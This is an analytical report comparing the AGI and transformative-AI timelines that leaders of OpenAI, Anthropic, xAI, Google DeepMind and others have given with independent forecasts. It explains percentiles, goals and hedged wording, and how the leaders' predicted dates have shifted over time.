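# When will transformative AI arrive? AI company leaders' dates compared with independent assessments

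## What is being compared, and what could explain a difference

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability or have some effect on society. Leaders of the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give their timelines in essays, interviews and submissions to governments. Outside forecasts come from officials and academics who write government and international reports, AI researchers who answer surveys, and forecasters who put probabilities on future events and track their accuracy. Company leaders have mostly named earlier dates than the outsiders and sounded surer of them, a difference this report calls the gap.

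Neither side's dates are a reliable standard for judging the other's. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters and found weaknesses in all of them. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also need to raise money. Published researchers understand the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting. Superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range political and economic questions, may know little about AI, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

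### How independent is independent?

A fully independent source would have nothing to gain from the answer, would not rely on the companies for evidence, and would not be made up of people who took up the subject because they already expected transformative AI soon. Hardly any source meets all three conditions.

Holden Karnofsky (2016) made an early and influential estimate in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, giving at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society within 20 years. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with no AI product to sell. But one of the three technical advisers he talked to most was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky warned readers that the three were friends and not a representative sample.

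Access to internal company information creates a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the public version of the study omits the specific evidence for one of its main judgements, about why progress had sped up. Readers therefore have to take that judgement on trust, even though METR is an outside body.

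Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe another case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test for AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social circles, so they may make the same mistakes. Their own report also has a tie of a kind to AI companies, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its prose, which the human authors checked and revised.

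### Transformative AI, AGI and powerful AI

Karnofsky coined "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects, so a system that lacked many human abilities would still qualify if it sped up science enough. Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers picture something much too small, along the lines of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. In Muehlhauser's charts of six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

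Even so, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that nobody has a clear test for when such a change has begun. Karnofsky offered a more concrete definition, which any of several developments would meet. One is AI that can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ on how much work it must do and which people it must match. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in circulation. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while another definition compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking, such as memory and reasoning. Surveys of researchers often use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached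 when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

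### The parts of a forecast

A usable forecast has an event, a date, a probability and a set of conditions. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published one in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance (the probability) that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks (the event) will arrive before 2028 (the date), if nobody deliberately slows development by much (the condition).

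A forecast may assume that governments will not halt AI development, and readers can easily overlook that condition. Two people who agree entirely about the technology can still give different dates because one makes this assumption and the other expects a halt.

The probability has to be a number, because people interpret the same word differently. In an example from *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one reader takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another takes it to mean at least 75%. Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares several, including the UN climate panel's, where "likely" means 66% to 100%, and NATO's, where it means 60% to 90%.

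Nobody who thinks carefully about AGI believes in a single date. A careful forecaster spreads the probability over many years, and that spread is a distribution. There are several ways to boil it down:

- A percentile is the year by which the forecaster gives a stated chance of the event. By the 10th percentile, the chance is 10%.
- The median is the 50th percentile, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.
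- The mode is the single most likely year.
- A range runs between two percentiles, for instance from the 10th to the 90th.

AGI forecasts usually have a long tail of late years, which makes the median later than the mode. The AI Futures Project's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, followed its authors' modal year, and their medians were later. When the group published new forecasts around the start of 2026, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians, or with the output of a new model, and reported the difference as a delay. The group corrected this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Its lead forecaster, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast later, but the change between medians was from 2028 to late 2030.

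### Thirteen years apart, and in full agreement

Suppose it is January 2026 and a journalist is writing about AGI. She calls two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, who happen to use the same definition and hold exactly the same distribution:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2031 | 25% |
| 2040 | 50% |

Ruth worries that the world is unprepared, and tells a journalist "it could come by 2027". When the journalist asks Omar for one best estimate, he says "2040". The journalist reports that experts are 13 years apart.

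Ruth and Omar agree about when AGI could arrive, but they gave different parts of their forecasts. Ruth gave her 10th percentile, 2027, and Omar gave his median, 2040. Ruth's median is also 2040, and Omar also thinks AGI could arrive by 2027. Both would want odds of at least three to one to bet that it arrives by the end of 2031.

In the same table, the chance of AGI arriving in 2026 or 2027 is 10%, or an average of five percentage points a year. The average falls to just under four points a year from 2028 to 2031 and just under three from 2032 to 2040. If the yearly chance falls smoothly, the single most likely year is 2026. A forecaster who reported that year, the mode, would sound more extreme than Ruth while thinking it 90% likely that 2027 will end without AGI.

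Real forecasts use phrasing like Ruth's. Teigen reports that "can" tends to point listeners to the extreme of a range rather than its middle, though the finding concerns durations, not forecast dates. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* pointed out that Amodei's 2024 essay, which said very capable AI could come as early as 2026, also allowed that it could take "much longer". Taken alone, that is compatible with Omar's median of 2040. But by January 2026 Amodei was writing of "a very strong chance" within the next few years, which nobody with that median could say. So the choice of percentile can explain only part of the gap.

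### Forecasts from different years

A forecast also depends on when it was made. According to the AI Futures Project's record, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, before it drifted out to late 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his forecast then moved earlier again. In about three months, his median for a lesser milestone, AI that a company would value above its entire staff of human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

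Forecasts are only comparable if people made them at about the same time. Much of the difference between a company leader's statement from 2025 and a forecast from 2022 may come from three years of news. The summary table in the 80,000 Hours review has this problem, as the review acknowledges. Its figures for company leaders date from January 2025, while its largest group of superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT changed many people's minds. Statements such as "one to two years away" also have to be converted to calendar years, counted from the day the speaker made them.

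### What could explain a real gap

If company leaders still expect transformative AI sooner when the forecasts compared use the same percentile and were made at the same time, three main explanations are possible. Leaders may have information that outsiders lack, they may have incentives to state or believe earlier dates, or they may define the AI they are forecasting differently. All three could be true at once, but they predict different observations.

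Private information could explain a difference, because companies use their models for months before the public does. Amodei appeals to this access, citing the view "from within Anthropic" and how the models due in the next few months look. Sarma and colleagues agree that companies have the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity measures.

If leaders' private information explains the gap, their past short-range predictions should have been more accurate than those outsiders made in the same months. Outsiders who gain access to a company should move towards its leaders' dates. The gap should shrink when companies release what they had been holding back. It should also be widest for predictions about the near future, because seeing an unreleased model helps a lot in predicting next year but hardly helps in predicting 2040.

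Some of this evidence is hard to read. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2029 to 2027 in the year of joining OpenAI, which is what private information predicts. But ChatGPT came out that same year, and a new employee picks up colleagues' opinions along with their data. Accuracy is the better test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and judged that most groups had been too slow and company leaders slightly too fast. (Benjamin Todd also wrote the 80,000 Hours review, so the two are not separate witnesses.)

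Incentives could work in two different ways. First, leaders might give earlier dates than they believe, because an early date helps to attract investors and staff. If so, their public dates would be earlier than the ones they give in private, and earlier than the dates implied by their companies' decisions when a mistake would cost money. They would give early dates more often around fundraising, their predictions would repeatedly prove too early, and people who leave and sell their shares would start giving later dates. Heavy spending by the companies would not count as independent support for the early dates because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the firms that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest claims. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears that a rival will get there first, whatever it believes about dates.

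Selection could also explain the gap, without any dishonesty. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years off is unlikely to found a company to build it. If selection is the explanation, leaders will have held early dates before they had anything to sell, will give the same dates in private as in public, and will keep their views after they leave. An honest leader with inside knowledge would behave the same way, so this behavior can't distinguish selection from inside knowledge. The accuracy of their forecasts can, at least partly, because selection alone doesn't improve foresight. Selection can also affect outsiders' forecasts. Karnofsky worried that people who answer surveys about advanced AI may be unusually keen on it, and 80,000 Hours has the same doubt about Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.

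Forecasts may also differ because they define arrival differently. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Amodei similarly suggests that AI could surpass everyone within one to two years, while many of the consequences for society take a few years longer.

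If definitions explain the gap, it should close when both sides forecast the same event, dates within a single group should shift when the wording does, and the leaders with the earliest dates should have the easiest targets. Dates do shift with wording. The same surveyed researchers put the automation of every occupation decades after the automation of every task. But "powerful AI" doesn't clearly fit the prediction about easier targets. It leaves out physical labour, which makes it easier to reach than HLMI, but it demands much more in intellectual work than most versions of AGI, which should make its date later than theirs.

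These three explanations may not be enough. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement about how far current methods will go.

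## Leaders who name dates before 2030

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have said that AI may match or overtake people at most intellectual work before 2030. Musk tends to predict it outright. Amodei tends to give the earliest date he finds plausible, and Altman's most precise dates are OpenAI's own goals.

### Goals, forecasts and "could"

Unlike a forecast, a goal describes what someone will try to do rather than what they expect to happen, and people often set goals they expect to miss.

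In October 2025, OpenAI announced goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In a written summary of the livestream where he presented them, Altman called these internal goals and warned that "we may totally fail". We can't infer a median date from this, because a company could have written the same thing whether it gave itself a 30% or a 90% chance of success.

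A company also gets to decide when it has met its own goal. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had the intern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an intern is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities. Over the previous six months, more than half of the AI agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. None of this contradicts the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction. But anyone who had forecast an AI that could replace a human intern would want a harder test. (Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would already choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.)

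OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 still stands. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions, well beyond doing tasks under direction. OpenAI also promised to slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough, and in the summer of 2026 it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. If it misses the March 2028 date, that may be because it chose to wait rather than because of a technical failure.

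Several journalists presented these goals as forecasts. The headline of Bellan (2025) was *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, but Bellan wrote in the article only that OpenAI was "tracking toward" one. The Information called the goals a "very specific prediction", and by July 2026 was reporting that Altman had "believed" OpenAI would have the intern by September. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used a more faithful headline, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

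Many of the leaders' other dates are not goals but incomplete forecasts. Like the imaginary Ruth, who says "it could come by 2027", the leaders give little indication of how likely the date is. A leader who says "will" instead leaves almost no room for a later date, so replacing "could" with "will" can change a forecast more than moving its date by a year.

### Altman stops dating AGI

Altman's early dates were for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and he hedged them heavily. In 2023 OpenAI called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In September 2024 Altman wrote in an essay, "The Intelligence Age", that it was "possible" superintelligence would arrive "in a few thousand days". He added that it might take longer, but that he was confident it would happen. Even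 if "a few thousand" means only two thousand, the date would be March 2030, just after the 2020s, and three thousand days would extend it to December 2032.

The headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, keeps the word "could". The headline of another article, *Openai Ceo Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is A Few Thousand Days Away*, has no hedge, though its text includes Altman's full sentence and the 2023 statement.

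Early in 2025, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" before the end of President Trump's term, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. "Probably" means better than even odds, and the term ends in January 2029, so Altman's median at the time was no later than that.

Altman then stopped giving dates for AGI. Asked during the October 2025 livestream when it would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and offered the March 2028 goal instead, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Around the end of that year, he told an interviewer that AGI "kind of went whooshing by", as quoted in Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, a digest of an Atlantic article. About a year earlier, he had expected it to arrive before 2029.

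In a 2026 note called "Built to benefit everyone", Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, estimated that AI systems would be doing a significant portion of the company's research by March 2028, TechRadar reported. This forecast is easier to meet than the earlier goal for the same date, because AI could do half of a laboratory's research while people still chose every question.

In an interview published at the start of September 2026, Altman discussed superintelligence again but gave no date. He said that a year earlier he had not expected "a short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but now "I think it may happen". He was describing a shift towards earlier dates, though "short-term" could mean two years or seven. The quotation appears in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacks Altman, Musk and the journalists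 who interview them.

### Amodei keeps to powerful AI

Almost all of Amodei's dates are for powerful AI or something close to it, which makes them easier to compare over time than Altman's. In "Machines of Loving Grace", the October 2024 essay that defined the term, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The Decoder described the same milestone as systems that some might call AGI, and Fast Company (2024) called it superintelligence.

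Amodei sounded more confident at Davos in January 2025. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Gizmodo quoted only that sentence, so the lack of context may make him sound more certain than he was. His threshold also differed from the essay's. Being better than almost all humans at biology is far easier than outdoing a Nobel laureate in it, although "almost all things" includes more than the essay's list of intellectual fields.

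Two months later, in an official submission to the White House office that was drawing up an AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the introduction it made a stronger claim with a later deadline: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. The two statements are compatible, because someone can think 2027 is possible and January 2029 nearly certain.

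Anthropic then dropped the hedge on the web page announcing the submission, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It changed "could" to "will", removed "as soon as", and narrowed 2027 to early 2027. Anthropic attributed this expectation to "Machines of Loving Grace", which gave 2026 only as the earliest date, so a journalist who quotes the web page accurately would still misrepresent the essay.

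In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". He saw "a decent chance" of the shorter wait and a very strong chance that it would arrive in the next few years. He also argued that if AI keeps improving exponentially, it "cannot possibly" take more than a few years to become better than people at essentially everything. He did not treat continued exponential improvement as certain, but he pointed out that the trend had held for a decade.

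Some of these statements conflict. Near the start of the essay, Amodei says that nothing in it is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", but a very strong chance is a likelihood. The later, more specific passage is probably the better guide to his actual forecast. Fortune (2026) kept the hedge when it reported the short date, writing that such systems "may materialize" within one to two years.

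In the essay, Amodei wrote that a second milestone, one generation of AI building the next by itself, might also be only one to two years away. This milestone resembles OpenAI's automated researcher, but Amodei presented it as a possibility, whereas OpenAI set a target.

### Musk predicts outright

In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that his "guess" was that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (2025). He had previously given 2029 as the date for full AGI. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes the sentence in full, but its headline omits "guess" and "probably".

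Musk also told Tangen that in five years "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed that of all humans, according to the longer quotation that Marcus gives. Morris paraphrased this as AI being smarter than every human on earth, which changed the milestone from a quantity of computing power to a level of intelligence. Musk has since made the claim about intelligence himself. Gizmodo reported that he said late in 2024 that AI would "100%" exceed the intelligence of all people combined by 2030, and that he again gave the end of 2025 for AI smarter than any single person.

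Davos in January 2026 is a good place to check the reporting, because there is an official transcript. The World Economic Forum has Musk saying that "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, then "I would say no later than next year". AI smarter than all of humanity would follow, probably by 2030 or 2031. News outlets reported this answer in several ways:

- NDTV quoted "might" correctly in the article, but its summary had Musk predicting that AI "will surpass human intelligence by the end of 2026".
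- In NDTV's *Davos 2026* (2026), AI was already smarter than any individual human.
- Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) printed "Definitely by next year" inside quotation marks. In the transcript Musk does not use that word about AI's arrival, although "no later than" is nearly as strong.

By the summer Musk was mostly predicting when AI would surpass humanity's combined intelligence. In June he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that this could happen within four to five years, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни появи ШІ сильнішого за людство* (2026). The Ukrainian site also reported that he had earlier suggested xAI might come close to AGI in 2026.

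In July Musk gave The Economist a similar date, but three outlets described three different milestones. Hungary's Népszava, in *Elon Musk* (2026), reported that AI would exceed the total intelligence of humanity in about five years. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reduced that to "human intelligence" in its headline. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026), reported that AI would do any task better than a person within five years. Musk may have said more than one of these things, since the interview lasted about 90 minutes. But a reader who saw only Ingham's headline could have concluded that he had pushed back his date for AI outsmarting a single human from 2027 to 2031.

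His predictions from late August onwards were shorter and had fewer qualifications. On 31 August he wrote on X that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) kept this wording in the headline, then softened the claim to AI matching or exceeding people in nearly all digital work.

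About three weeks later, Musk replied to the computer scientist François Chollet, who in 2021 had predicted that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative. He wrote that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest, according to Jin (2026) in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*. He no longer made an exception for physical work, and he allowed an extra year. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, changed Musk's "will" to "could".

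According to Kommersant, Musk wrote in October that a super-persuasive superintelligence would overwhelm a great many people at once, perhaps including himself. He didn't say when he expected this to happen.

### How the dates moved

The table converts phrases such as "next year" into calendar dates. "Possibility" marks a statement that something could or may happen, where the speaker doesn't indicate that it is more likely than not.

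| Speaker | When | Milestone | Date given | Wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | AI beyond expert skill in most fields | By 2033 | "conceivable" | Possibility |
| Altman | Sept 2024 | Superintelligence | About 2030–2032 | "possible", may take longer | Possibility |
| Altman | Early 2025 | AGI | By Jan 2029 | "probably" | Forecast |
| Altman | Oct 2025 | Automated research intern | Sept 2026 | "may totally fail" | Goal |
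| Altman | Oct 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "may totally fail" | Goal |
| Altman and Pachocki | 2026 | AI does a significant portion of OpenAI's research | March 2028 | an estimate | Forecast |
| Altman | Sept 2026 | Superintelligence | "short-term" | "may happen" | Possibility |
| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "strong progress" | Goal |
| Amodei | Oct 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | could take "much longer" | Possibility |
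| Amodei | Jan 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "will" | Forecast |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "could" | Possibility |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | By Jan 2029 | "will" | Forecast |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 to early 2028 | "a decent chance" | Possibility |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | Powerful AI | Next few years | "a very strong chance" | Forecast |
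| Amodei | Jan 2026 | AI builds its successor by itself | Early 2027 to early 2028 | "may" | Possibility |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | "my guess", "probably" | Forecast |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI's computing exceeds all humans' | 2029 | "probably" | Forecast |
| Musk | Late 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | By 2030 | "100%" | Forecast |
| Musk | Jan 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "might", then "no later than" | Forecast |
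| Musk | Jan 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity | 2030 or 2031 | "probably" | Forecast |
| Musk | July 2026 | AI exceeds humanity's total intelligence | About 2031 | "about five years", as reported | Forecast |
| Musk | Aug 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | "will" | Forecast |
| Musk | Sept 2026 | AI surpasses people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | "will" | Forecast |

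Musk's predicted dates have moved later roughly as fast as time has passed. In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any one person in about 20 months, and in January 2026 he predicted it in 11 to 23 months. He predicted AI that outdoes humanity as a whole in five years in April 2024, and in about five years in July 2026.

Marcus accuses Musk of quietly pushing the date back from 2025 to 2027. He bases this on the August 2026 post, which is an imperfect comparison because "anything digital" is a different milestone from "smarter than any one human". The Davos statement is a better comparison because it repeats the 2024 milestone almost word for word. It gives a date one to two years later, so Marcus is right about the direction.

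A forecaster can keep moving a date without having made a mistake. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 40% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. The median wait is then about 16 months, and if a year passes and nothing has happened, it is still about 16 months. This justifies moving a date given as "my guess" or "probably", but not one given as "no later than next year", because anyone who extends a final deadline is admitting that the first one was wrong. In January, Musk gave 2027 as his final deadline, and in September he gave 2028, though the September prediction required more of AI because it covered all fields.

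Amodei's earliest date has also slipped, by about a year in 15 months. "Machines of Loving Grace" gave 2026 as the earliest date. In January 2026 he said "1–2 years", which means early 2027 at the soonest, though he presented this as something he had already written in that essay. His latest date has stayed roughly the same, since "the next few years" in 2026 is close to Anthropic's January 2029. This pattern is easier to defend than Musk's, because an earliest possible date can pass without proving the forecast wrong.

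OpenAI did not change its March 2028 goal in the ten months between announcing it and the September 2026 update. Altman's early 2025 AGI forecast has about two years left to run, but he has changed the milestone. He has since called the term "AGI" overloaded and spoken of AGI as something that has already gone by, so it is hard to say what would now make the forecast right or wrong.

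## Why company leaders disagree with one another

Several leaders of AI companies give later dates than Altman, Amodei and Musk, or won't give one. Some mean a different kind of AI, and some doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. A few think that AGI has already arrived, or that the term isn't useful.

### Harder and easier versions of AGI

Two of Google DeepMind's founders have given different dates, largely because they mean different things by AGI. Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, has kept his date close to 2028 for more than a decade. In December 2025 he gave even odds that "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, would arrive by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which would also match the best human minds, to take some years longer.

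Demis Hassabis uses a more demanding definition of AGI. He defined it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". At Davos in January 2026, he said he also includes working robots, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript of his conversation with Amodei.

Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, which two outlets describe differently. According to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, the system learns only what people knew up to 1911 and has to work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, puts the cut-off at 1901 and says the system has to produce what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Nearly every physicist, past or present, would fail either version. A system could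 therefore match most people at most intellectual work, which would satisfy many definitions of AGI, and still fall far short of what Hassabis is forecasting.

Microsoft's leaders also judge AI progress by different measures. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would do most professional office tasks at a human level within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said a year earlier that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were just gaming benchmarks. He preferred to look at whether the world economy was growing at 10% a year, about three times its usual rate. This test measures AI's economic effects, so it is closer to Karnofsky's transformative AI than to AGI, and Nadella gave no date for it. Both men could be right, since AI could do an accountant's tasks in 2027 without tripling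 economic growth.

### Leaders who think AGI is already here

When an interviewer asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how many years away AGI was, he said he thought it was now. As 程 reports, he then put the odds of thousands of AI agents building a trillion-dollar Nvidia on their own at zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that humanity had entered the AGI era.

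Amodei disagreed with this sort of claim in February, telling the podcaster Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI". If a data centre full of AI geniuses existed, he said, everyone in Washington would know. AI improved between February and September, so he and Brockman may not contradict each other. But Huang's caveat shows that his threshold is low. If thousands of agents together have no chance of building a company, they fall well short of powerful AI in Amodei's sense. Counting Huang's answer as a forecast of 2026 and averaging it with the other leaders' dates would be a mistake.

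### Doubts about the method

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and left to found AMI Labs, objects to the language-model approach itself. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about how the physical world behaves, so making the models larger will not teach them to plan as people do. He wants to build systems around a "world model", an internal simulation that predicts the results of the system's possible actions.

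LeCun's own hopes are modest. 程 mocks him by stringing his hedges together into the claim that, in the best case, there is hope of proving within five years that his approach is on the right path. That timeline is for a research result, and AGI would come later. If LeCun is right about language models, Amodei is wrong because he is extrapolating a trend that will stop short of AGI, not because his date is a few years too early.

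Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a milder version of this doubt. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he said that today's models generalise far worse than people do, and that the field needs new research as well as more computing power. He gave a range of 5 to 20 years, or 2030 to 2045, for a system that learns as well as a person. Such a wide range makes sense if progress depends on new ideas, because nobody can predict when those will come by extending a trend line, as they can with computing power.

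Leaders of Chinese laboratories have made few first-hand statements about dates. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said AGI might be two, five or ten years away, though he was sure it would come in his lifetime. He added that people within DeepSeek disagreed about how to reach it.

Hassabis is somewhere between Amodei and LeCun on method. In an interview transcript on Versolexis, he says Google DeepMind splits its effort evenly between scaling and innovation, and bets that AGI will need both. The Decoder reported that LeCun shared Hassabis's caution, and that Hassabis considered combining world models with planning a key challenge. Unlike LeCun, Hassabis has not given up on the industry's current approach, and he became much more confident in it during 2026.

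### Hassabis's date gets earlier

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis seemed to give two different forecasts in one conversation. The moderator reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and Hassabis said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later he described his timelines as "like five to 10 years away", or 2031 to 2036. A 50% chance by the end of 2030 would put half of the probability before that range begins. The 50% figure is probably the better guide because it has a date and a probability, while the range was a passing remark about how little time the world has to prepare.

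In April, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thought AGI very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to the Shanghai news site The Paper. In May he said it could come in four years or sooner, which Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributed to his growing confidence in the industry's technical direction. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* then quoted him at Stanford as saying "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". The Paper reported the Stanford forecast as three to five years.

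Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind in August to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) described this as formalising a shift from daily management to AGI strategy and science. In his note to staff, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand".

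By October Hassabis was telling The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) converted the estimate to 2028 or 2029.

Measured from his 50% date, he moved his forecast by only one or two years, though comparing "five to ten years" with "two to three" makes it look as if he cut it by more than half in nine months. Kanchwala called the exact path disputed, noting that news outlets disagreed about the earlier figures.

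### Amodei and Hassabis compared

Company leaders with inside access can still disagree about timing. In early 2026, Amodei and Hassabis each ran a leading laboratory and could use its models before the public did. At Davos, Amodei said AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer", while Hassabis spoke of five to ten.

One disagreement is about learning on the job. A language model largely stops learning when its training ends. It can use the documents and instructions it is given, but it does not build up experience over months as an employee does. Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" and that models also need better memory. Kostov's forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030*, adds consistency and an understanding of physics to Hassabis's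 list of unsolved problems.

Amodei told Patel that AI might not need continual learning. A model can take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which he compared to days of human learning, and training has already given it broader knowledge than any person has. He thought this might be enough for powerful AI, or would at least come close. He also saw a good chance that someone would solve continual learning within a year or two.

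Patel was not convinced, and he still hires people for simple text tasks because a model might do them at a level of seven out of ten and then never improve with his feedback. Amodei answered that programmers rarely complain about this, since a model can read a company's whole codebase before it starts. But Patel pointed out that a codebase is an unusually complete written record of what a worker needs to know. Few jobs have such a record, which weakens Amodei's argument because much of his evidence comes from coding.

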